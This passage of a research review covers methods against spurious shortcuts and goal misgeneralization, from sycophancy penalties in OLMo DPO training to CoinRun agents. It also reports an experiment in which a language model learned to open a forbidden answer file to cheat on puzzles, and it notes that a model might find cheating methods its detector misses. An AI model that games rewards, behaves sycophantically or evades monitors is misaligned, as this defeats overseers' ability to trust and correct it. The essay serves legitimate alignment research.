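With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, while average performance on six benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, shifted the balance between limiting sycophancy and improving benchmark performance. The method also worked on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with suitable values of λ between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is less certain because ordinary DPO increased its sycophancy less, leaving a smaller effect to prevent.

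The penalty seems to have worked mostly by changing the layers below the penalized layer. Fel and colleagues replaced layers of the ordinary DPO model with the corresponding layers from the penalized model. Replacing five consecutive layers that ended at or just above the penalized layer gave about three-quarters of the full reduction in sycophancy, with almost no change in benchmark scores. Replacing any single layer above the penalized layer had no effect, so the later layers had not simply learned to ignore the direction. The original direction still detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.931, down from 0.981, and a new linear probe detected it perfectly.

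The conversations used to find the direction were very similar to those used to test the result, since both involved challenges to answers on multiple-choice questions. Sycophancy can also be flattery or agreement with a user's opinions, and the experiment does not show whether the penalty would reduce those.

### Why most of the alternatives failed

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to limit what a model learns from DPO, and it reduces the gains in both sycophancy and capability. Fel and colleagues used this as a baseline for judging the other methods.

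| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes pairs that score highly along the sycophancy direction | About the same trade-off as a lower learning rate |
| Reward shaping | Adjusts the training signal for each example by its sycophancy score | About the same |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior | About the same |
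| Preventative steering | Adds the sycophancy direction to the activations during training | Better |
| Gradient × input penalty | Penalizes the margin's reliance on the direction | Best |

Inoculation prompting is supposed to tie the unwanted behavior to the added instruction, so that the behavior disappears when the instruction is removed. Preventative steering instead adds a direction to the model's activations during training. Because this direction already shifts the activations toward sycophancy, changing the weights to produce the same shift lowers the training loss less. Developers stop adding the direction after training.

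Fel and colleagues suspect that the weaker methods failed because they need some sign of the behavior in individual examples. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly, as one would expect if the signal is spread over the whole dataset. Preventative steering and gradient × input do not depend on finding sycophantic examples. The researchers think both methods change the gradient itself strongly enough to keep updates out of the sycophantic direction.

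This explanation also has to account for the failure of two attribution penalties, shuffle and random noise along the direction. Shuffle depends on differences between examples, which may have been small. If the examples' positions along the direction had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, gradient × input would penalize a linear readout about 50 times as heavily as shuffle for the same reliance.

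But a larger λ could make up for this difference, and the argument doesn't apply to noise, because the designer chooses how much noise to add. So it is still unclear why only gradient × input worked. At the middle layer of the Waterbirds network, the order was reversed, with shuffle the best of the penalties and gradient × input the worst. A developer with a new problem would therefore have to test several penalties.

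### Three meanings of scaling

Scaling can mean that the compute a method needs stays manageable, that the relevant concepts become easier to locate in larger models, or that the method's results hold up under the much longer training of frontier models. The evidence is strongest that the compute stays manageable.

In Dreyer and colleagues' image experiments, a penalty at an internal layer slowed training much less than one on the input, and the OLMo experiments show that the extra computation is manageable at 32 billion parameters. Re-estimating the direction can add substantially to that computation. If every update uses all 4,706 conversations, it processes more text samples than the 2,560 responses in ten training steps, although it needs no gradients for them. But a fixed direction also worked in these experiments, so a developer might be able to skip the updates. Finding a good λ requires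 a separate training run for each value, but similar values worked at all three model sizes, so developers may be able to choose λ on a small model.

There is less evidence that concepts become easier to locate as models grow. Fel and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models represented abstract concepts in a form that was easier to read and carried over better to new contexts. Their own success at different model sizes fits this, but they compared only three models, from two generations of OLMo, and did not set out to measure how hard the concept was to find.

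Even in the smallest model, finding a good direction took several attempts. The researchers tested candidates by adding them to the model's activations and measuring how often the model changed its answer. The best candidate came from pairs of replies that stated the stance explicitly, such as an apology for a mistake or a statement of confidence in the first answer. Adding this direction could move the sycophancy rate anywhere between 0% and 90%, whereas a random direction lowered the rate only to 43%. When a language model described the training text that activated the best direction most strongly, it mostly mentioned formatting and boilerplate. Someone who did not already suspect sycophancy would have had trouble recognizing it from those examples.

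Fel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results hold in frontier-length training. Their run of 975 steps gave the model little time to encode sycophancy in a way that the penalty misses. Longer training can undo this kind of intervention. In the insecure code experiment, a second pass through the data brought back most of the misalignment that blocking a labeled direction had prevented. The penalty's effect also has to last through later stages of training. The original OLMo model's sycophancy stayed about the same through the reinforcement learning that followed DPO, but this doesn't show that a penalized model's sycophancy would also stay the same.

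### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs a concept direction but no attribution. A designer identifies directions that represent unwanted concepts, and the training program removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Weight changes therefore cannot lower the loss by strengthening the concepts along those directions. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the removal.

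Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare published CAFT results with their own method, GRASP, on the 32-billion-parameter coding model. One version of CAFT finds candidate directions using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder. The task score, the share of code completions with a vulnerability, was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
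|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT reduced misalignment, but the model also learned the task less well. Removing a direction completely is likely to have this effect, because the task may require some of the information along it. A moderate attribution penalty can let the model keep using the direction to some extent if doing so helps enough with the task. The table doesn't show whether this is an advantage in practice, because it includes no attribution penalty and the OLMo experiments used different data.

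Removing the direction only after training can do more damage. In the experiment with bad medical advice, this reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model refused to answer 65 of 800 general questions, and its task score fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5.

### Making a reward model ignore listed shortcuts

Developers who train a separate reward model can measure its dependence on shortcuts from its scores alone. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a method called PRISM. They first compute a list of features for each response. These include its length, the variety of its vocabulary, and ratings by GPT-4o of qualities such as sycophancy. For each pair, the training loss is then

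−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where m is the reward model's margin. K is close to 1 if the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 if they are very different. Subtracting λ₁K makes the model work for a slightly larger margin when the shortcuts offer little help. R is computed over a batch of responses. It squares the correlation between the reward and each shortcut and adds up the results.

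R probably accounts for most of the method's effect. λ₁ was never above 0.1 in the experiments, so the first change could raise the weight of an undecided pair by only about 5%.

On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's scores correlated strongly with length and somewhat with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations were near zero. On another test, RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model from the project that had collected the training data.

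However, a reward can correlate with a feature without relying on it. Suppose the quality and length of responses both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A reward equal to quality does not depend on length but still correlates with it, so PRISM would penalize that reward. A reward of quality − 0.5 × length has no correlation with length, but it gives the shorter of two equally good responses a higher score. The problem is worse if the list includes a feature that should affect the reward. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate helpfulness, which most designers would consider a core feature.

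The near-zero correlations also did not make the reward model robust to style. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response has the more impressive style. PRISM chose the better response in 46.9% of these pairs, slightly below chance and behind the best competing model's 53.0%. Its overall score of 71.0% was still the highest in the comparison, although the competing models had different training data.

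PRISM would probably not have prevented OLMo's sycophancy, because it depends on ratings of individual responses. If fewer than 1% of the pairs look sycophantic, the sycophancy ratings vary little, which leaves little for the reward to correlate with.

### Training on ties

Tie training uses ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in other ways. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add ties to the ordinary training pairs and choose at random which response in each tie to label as preferred. The DPO loss stays the same, and the method needs neither a concept direction nor a list of features.

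If the model's margin between the two responses is m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) with one label and log(1 + eᵐ) with the other. Each label has a probability of one half, so the expected loss is

½ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ log(1 + eᵐ) = ½ log(2 + eᵐ + e⁻ᵐ)

The expression in the last bracket equals (eᵐᐟ² + e⁻ᵐᐟ²)², and the square cancels the factor of ½. The expected loss is therefore

log(eᵐᐟ² + e⁻ᵐᐟ²) = log(2 cosh(m/2)) ≈ log 2 + m²/8

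where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The approximation holds for small margins. At m = 1, for example, the exact loss is 0.813 and the approximation gives 0.818. The constant log 2 has no effect on training, so a tie adds a penalty of about m²/8.

If the two responses have the same core features, the margin m is how much the reward changes when only the other features change. This is the definition of reliance, so ties act as a penalty on squared reliance. In the linear two-feature model, a tie whose responses differ by 1 in the spurious feature has a margin of w₂, that feature's weight, and adds a penalty of about w₂²/8. The proportion of ties now sets the strength of the penalty, as λ did in the earlier penalty λw₂².

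A tie compares two complete responses, so it can detect a dependence that a gradient would miss, such as the steep sigmoid's. For large margins m, the tie's loss grows like |m|/2 instead of m²/8, so its gradient with respect to m levels off.

More pairs of the ordinary kind may not have this effect. Moya and colleagues analyze a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that, when margins are small, DPO generally gives a spurious feature some weight if chosen responses have more of it on average or if it varies together with a core feature. Extra data from the same source changes neither condition. Their formula allows an exception when people's choices depend only on the core features, in exactly the way the DPO loss assumes. The two effects then cancel, and enough data would remove the spurious weight. So the result matters most when the spurious feature helps predict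 the labels beyond what the core features explain.

Ties change the balance because they penalize spurious weights but not core weights. Suppose the spurious features vary equally in every direction, and their differences have five times as much variance in ties as in ordinary pairs. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, the theory predicts that the spurious weights fall to at most 37.5% of their size without ties. Linear models matched the theory. In a small neural network, making a quarter of the training pairs ties raised accuracy on pairs with a reversed spurious correlation from about 25% to about 70%.

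### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues also tested tie training on Llama 3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, which had to recommend one of two hotels. The better choice depended on attributes such as price, distance and rating. Other details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, indicated the better hotel in training but did not affect its quality. For the ties, they paired hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible.

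| Irrelevant details in the test | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Indicate the better hotel, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Unrelated to quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Indicate the worse hotel | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Training with ties greatly improved accuracy when the correlation reversed and did not reduce it when the correlation stayed the same. The tie-trained model was more accurate with reversed details than with unrelated ones. If it had still been following the old correlation, the reversed details should have hurt it more, so its remaining errors probably have another cause.

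A tie is more useful for training when the model scores its two responses differently. The slope of the tie's loss is ½ tanh(m/2), which is zero when the margin m is zero, so training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores the responses equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore train a model with ordinary DPO, compute its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with margins furthest from zero. The selection step requires no gradients. In a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties selected this way gave an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the model had to prefer the safer of two responses and the shortcut was the number of emojis, selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

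The researchers could make these ties automatically because they knew which details were irrelevant. For the hotels, they replaced seven fields in the description, and for the other task they deleted the emojis. Making reliable ties from natural preference data remains an unsolved problem. In principle, nobody has to name the spurious features, since a tie penalizes reliance on anything that differs between the two responses. But someone still has to judge that the responses are equally good. A judge who favors longer answers, for example, might rate a long answer equal to a better short one, and training on that tie would penalize reliance on quality.

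A sycophantic reply that gives up a correct answer is worse than a reply that keeps it, so the two do not naturally form a tie. A developer could instead use them as an ordinary DPO pair, with the firm reply as the chosen one. Fel and colleagues collected thousands of labeled conversations to estimate their direction, and similar conversations could supply these pairs. Adding the pairs to OLMo's training data would provide a useful comparison for the penalty, since both methods would start from nearly the same information.

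## From image classifiers to agents that pursue goals

A classifier or reward model produces one score at a time, so a designer can ask whether that score depends on a spurious feature. An agent with the wrong goal takes a long series of actions, each of which may look reasonable on its own. No published experiment seems to have tested an attribution penalty on CoinRun or any other standard goal misgeneralization task, so any argument that the classifier results apply to goals must rely on how similar goals are to features and on a few experiments that come close to such a test.

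### Why CoinRun is harder than Waterbirds

A Waterbirds classifier can do the whole task without using the background, but a CoinRun agent needs its tendency to move right. The agent sees only the part of the level around it, so the coin is off the screen for most of the run, and moving right is the best way to find it.

In a simple model, the agent's preference for moving right over left is b + c·d, where b and c are learned weights and d is 1 if the agent sees a coin to its right, −1 if it sees one to its left, and 0 if it sees none. Training pushes this preference toward 1 in every frame. In the original levels, d is always 0 or 1. The frames without a coin require b = 1, and the frames with a coin then require c = 0. The only perfect fit ignores the coin, so the agent keeps going right even when the coin is on its left.

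No feature of the image causes this behavior. Because b is a constant, its gradient with respect to every pixel is zero, so a penalty on input attributions would not affect it. A designer could penalize b itself by adding λb² to a squared-error loss. If half the frames show no coin and λ is 1, training ends at b = ⅓ and c = ⅔. The agent then prefers left when the coin is on the left and right when it sees no coin, but both preferences are a third as strong as the original one. Unlike in the earlier two-feature model, no solution both fits the training data perfectly and has zero penalty, so the penalty always reduces competence somewhat.

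A real network has no single weight b to penalize. The tendency to move right may be spread over many layers, and the experiment by Trinh and colleagues suggested that the network may not encode the coin's direction at all.

A mask wouldn't solve the problem either. The end wall is the obvious part of the image to mask, since the critic's attribution maps highlighted it, but the agent ran through that wall when Koch and colleagues made it permeable. Masking all the walls and platforms would be worse, because the agent needs them to decide when to jump. Penalizing reliance on them could make the agent worse at avoiding obstacles without changing its tendency to run right.

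Even an agent that relies on the right feature can have the wrong objective. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network meant to reward an agent for reaching a goal block in a grid. Its attributions correctly pointed to the goal block, but the network had learned to output 0 when a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. This worked in training because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. When the researchers added many goal blocks, the output became a large negative number. An agent trained on this reward would have an incentive to destroy the goal. A penalty on every input except the goal block would not have detected the problem.

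The direction of an effect therefore matters as much as its size, but attribution penalties usually square the attributions, which discards their sign. Keeping the sign may not help much. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues, reports that the sign of the critic's attributions was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws, which are obstacles, sometimes appeared to have a positive effect.

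A penalty on the network's internal activations would need a direction along which they change when the agent's destination changes. Some agents have internal representations of where they are going. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find vectors for concepts such as "never" and "down" at particular squares of a level. Adding these vectors to an agent's activations changed its plan.

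But these vectors describe a route, and an agent has to plan routes whatever its goal is, so penalizing its reliance on them would damage its navigation. The penalty would have to act on whatever selects the destination. To find that, the designer would need situations where the coin and the right-hand end are in different places, and a designer who can create such levels in CoinRun can also train on them.

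### Removing the opponent in Pong

In the clearest repair of a known shortcut in a game-playing agent, researchers removed the feature instead of penalizing the agent for relying on it. In the video game Pong, an agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

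Delfosse and colleagues discovered this with an agent that makes decisions in readable steps. It starts from a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of this agent and of ordinary deep learning agents fell to about the level of random play. Attribution maps for the ordinary agents had not revealed this dependence on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

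Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. This worked because the opponent was a separate item on the list and the ball alone provides enough information to play well.

A list for CoinRun might contain the agent, the coin, the obstacles and the walls. Deleting the walls from the list would make navigation impossible, and deleting any other item would not remove the agent's constant tendency to move right. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that mazes and platform games need richer concepts than a list of objects.

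Pong is also a doubtful case of goal misgeneralization. When the opponent wasn't visible, the agent failed even to hit the ball, rather than competently pursuing another goal. Its problem was closer to a classifier's shortcut, because it used the wrong evidence to locate the ball. To change what an agent was trying to do, Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward. In the game Kangaroo, agents earned more by punching monkeys than by rescuing the captive young kangaroo, so the researchers added a reward based on the agent's distance to the young kangaroo.

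Fixing one shortcut also doesn't make an agent reliable in general. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 15 modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, the cars stood still while the player crossed the road. Human players improved clearly on 13 of the 15 games. The most robust of the ordinary agents lost more than half its performance on 10. Agents with decision trees and object lists did better, losing less than 30% on 9 games, but still had large losses on most of the games whose rules had changed.

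### Attribution methods for agents

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) comes closer to testing a penalty on an agent. Its agents learned by imitating human players, which can go wrong when something on the screen reveals the player's action. For example, a driving agent may learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, because the light was on every time the human driver braked.

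Their penalty uses recordings of where the players looked. At each training step, the program averages the size of the activations at each location in the last convolutional layer and turns the averages into a map. The loss grows with the squared difference between this map and a map of the player's gaze. This resembles the activation penalty of Zhang and colleagues, except that it also encourages activity in the relevant areas. Nobody has to name the spurious feature, but the method assumes that the players didn't look at it.

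The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari games, with and without an on-screen indicator of the player's previous action. An agent can imitate the recordings fairly well by repeating this action, but it plays badly on its own. In the games with the indicator, the penalty raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain imitation, compared with 12.8% for the next-best penalty. It also raised scores by 13.0% in the normal games, so part of the benefit probably had nothing to do with the indicator.

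The penalty solved only part of the problem. In Q*bert, the indicator cut the plain imitator's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and the penalty raised it to only 5,840. In Road Runner, the penalty made almost no difference. In a driving simulator, it improved performance by 8.2% on training routes and by 8.5% on new ones.

As in Pong, relying on the shortcut made these agents less skillful rather than leading them to do something else skillfully. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that their method is not designed for shortcuts that extend over time, such as inferring the last action from earlier frames and repeating it. The method has the same difficulty with a persistent tendency to move right, because that tendency has no particular location on the screen.

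Saliency-guided Q-networks apply attributions to reinforcement learning itself. A Q-network estimates how much reward will follow from each action. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to its training:

1. The program computes the attribution of the Q-value to each pixel and keeps only the pixels with the highest values. It then penalizes the squared difference between the Q-value for the full image and the Q-value for an image with only those pixels.
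2. The network learns to predict which pixels were important from an altered copy of the image, so that its internal features become less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

The method outperformed earlier ones on a benchmark of simulated control tasks with visual changes such as distracting backgrounds. The goal of each task stayed the same, so the results measure how well the method preserved competence.

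The method also receives no outside information about which features are spurious. It treats whatever the network already relies on as relevant, and Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes reasonably good initial attributions. In CoinRun, the method might strengthen the critic's dependence on the end wall. Its main version also computes attributions with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights.

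### How features shape an agent's goals

Penalizing a feature is more likely to change an agent's goal if the goal is built out of features. Maze experiments by Brown and Young suggest that goals often are, at least in small agents. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout training, while others had a second training stage with a different goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

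Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict choices between held-out pairs. For agents trained without distracting objects, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence, and the color black had the weakest.

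Preferences from the first training stage survived the second, even when the second goal didn't share the preferred feature. If the two goals did share a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new one less. A simple additive model behaves the same way. Suppose an agent values an object by adding a weight for its color to a weight for its shape, and training adjusts both weights equally until the goal's total is 1:

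| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the agent still values diamonds even though the second stage contained none. The cross gets less weight than it would without the first stage, because red already provides half of the required total.

Because the preference for diamonds persists, a designer who adds a penalty only in the second stage has to remove it using data that contain no diamonds. Gradient × input would be zero if the diamond feature were always zero in those data. The plain gradient could still measure the dependence if the designer had already found the right direction using other images. Adding the penalty in the first stage would avoid this problem. Brown and Young did not test penalties, so these are predictions from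 a toy model.

The features that agents use can also differ from the ones people would name. Koch and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach a yellow object relied more on color than on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Images store color in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel.

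The random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, partly determined which channel an agent used. Most agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. These agents had probably learned to look for green, although their choice looked like a preference for shape. In a version with black backgrounds, the agents' preference between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

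A penalty on "yellow" could miss what such an agent relies on. Testing one trained agent may also not be enough. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, exactly one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Penalizing a forbidden action

Fel and colleagues used an internal measurement to change the behavior of a much larger agent, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model solved puzzles in which it had to combine numbers from one file to reach a target. The prompt gave an interval containing the target. A second file contained the exact target, but the model was instructed not to open it. A correct answer after n attempts earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, whether or not the model had opened the forbidden file.

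The model produced 32 runs for each puzzle. For each run, the researchers recorded the furthest that the activations at layer 19 moved along a direction associated with cheating. They estimated this direction either from permitted and forbidden actions by the original model or from synthetic examples of honest and cheating solutions to programming tasks. They then subtracted up to 0.4 from a run's reward for every standard deviation its value was above the group average, and added reward in the same way for runs below the average.

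For example, suppose two runs solve the puzzle on the first attempt. With the adjustment at full strength, a run one standard deviation above the average gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a run one below it gets 1.4. The adjustment is weaker when all 32 runs earn similar rewards.

After training the models on these number puzzles, called Countdown, the researchers tested them on 512 chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move.

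| Model | Countdown: opened the file | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: opened the file | Chess: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Cost based on the model's own activations | Near 0% | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Cost based on a separate, fixed model | Near 0% | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 71% |

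Ordinary training and training with a random direction both reached 100% cheating within ten updates. Discarding every run that opened the file worked in only one of three trials, perhaps because it removed the reward for cheating without penalizing it.

This penalty applies to the expression of a behavior rather than to reliance on a feature. It makes runs that show signs of cheating less likely. The model may still need to recognize the forbidden file to avoid it, just as a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. A penalty on reliance could interfere with that recognition.

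The experiment also involves a flawed reward. A model that opens the file gets full reward, so it has not misgeneralized its goal by the test that Koch and colleagues proposed. A program could detect the forbidden action from the file name and subtract reward directly. An internal score would be more valuable for misbehavior that no simple rule can detect. A direction taken from programming examples worked, which is encouraging for such cases because it shows that the score doesn't have to come from the task itself.

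The carryover to chess shows that the model learned something broader than avoiding one file name. But the two tasks are very similar, since both include an explicit instruction not to open a file that contains the answer. The model may also rely on a different shortcut in the honest runs. In every Countdown puzzle, the target was the lowest number in the interval, and a model could get full reward by learning this. If it did, it would fail on puzzles with the target elsewhere in the interval, and the penalty for cheating would not prevent that.

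Another method, from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), adds a small module to the network to absorb unwanted behavior during reinforcement learning. Developers remove the module after training. The paper applies this to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Like the penalty in Countdown, the method targets behavior and doesn't require an attribution.

### Changing the levels or inferring the reward

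For CoinRun, moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels is still the simplest remedy. Minimax regret can make good use of such levels when they are rare. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return it gets. Ordinary training minimizes the average regret over a fixed set of levels, while minimax regret aims to minimize regret on whichever mixture of levels makes it highest.

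Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that always runs to the right fails completely in the 1% of levels where the coin is elsewhere. Its average regret is only 0.01, but its regret is 1 on the worst mixture, which contains only those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an approximate solution to the minimax problem cannot have this failure. They assume the agent can observe the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it encounters after deployment.

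In practice, a program has to search for high-regret levels. One method stores these levels and trains on them repeatedly, and a more advanced method also makes small changes to them. In a maze where ordinary training needed a distinguishing level about 10% of the time, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. When the researchers supplied the exact best possible return for each level, the more advanced method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%.

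When the program doesn't know the best possible return, it uses the highest return seen so far as an estimate. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. High returns were hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the program underestimated the agent's regret there, and ordinary training did better than the advanced method. The methods also failed when distinguishing levels never occurred, unless the program could create them by editing other levels.

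ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) needs the new levels but not their rewards. Armstrong and colleagues first let an agent learn from ordinary CoinRun levels, where it could see which situations earned a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. From these images and the original rewards, ACE produced two hypotheses about what earns a reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

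A person could then look at one typical image for each hypothesis and choose the right one. After another 100,000 training steps with the chosen hypothesis as its reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels. An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42%, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. Even the best of these agents missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to determine why it worked.

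| Method | Must the designer know the proxy in advance? | Needs levels where the goals differ? | Needs correct rewards in those levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Yes | Not for training, but often to locate the feature | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |
| ACE | No, but a person may choose between hypotheses | Yes | No |

An attribution penalty is therefore most attractive when a designer knows the proxy but cannot obtain rewards in situations where the proxy fails. Unlabeled levels could help here too, since images with the coin in different places might reveal how the network represents the coin's position. A designer could also let ACE propose the competing goals and then try to penalize the wrong one, although finding that goal inside the agent would remain difficult.

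### Goals that no single direction captures

Another objection is that a capable model may not represent its goal along a single direction. The goal could combine several concepts, or the model could pursue it through different computations in different situations. A penalty on one direction would then leave most of the goal in place.

Fel and colleagues reply that they use a single direction mainly for simplicity and that a penalty can cover several at once. In their chest X-ray experiment, eight directions worked better than one. They also cite research on concepts with several dimensions or curved shapes, which a linear probe can often still read. But this research suggests that changing such a concept may require a nonlinear intervention, and a reliance penalty depends on knowing how the activations change.

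Penalizing more directions also carries a risk. Suppose an agent represents the bearing of its destination, θ, with two activations, cos θ and sin θ. A penalty on the first would discourage the agent from responding to the east–west part of the bearing but not the north–south part. Penalizing both would cover every bearing, but if the agent uses the same activations to head for the coin, it would also lose the ability to do that. Pursuing the right goal and pursuing the wrong one may involve much of the same computation, whereas a chest drain and a collapsed lung are different things in an X-ray.

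Brown and Young provide some evidence that goals can have a simpler structure. They predicted their agents' preferences from the training history using a model with only a few variables, and the model also worked for kinds of training they had not used to fit it. However, they fitted the variables to the agents' behavior and did not locate them inside the networks, so a goal that is simple to describe may still be spread over many activations. The agents' task was also simple, reaching colored shapes in small mazes, and larger models could have much more complicated goals.

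The Countdown experiment partly avoids the problem, because penalizing behavior requires only a detector for signs of the goal, not a complete description of it. This works as long as the model's other ways of pursuing the goal produce similar signs. A model that had learned to get high scores by any available means might stop opening forbidden files and find a method the detector was never trained to recognize.
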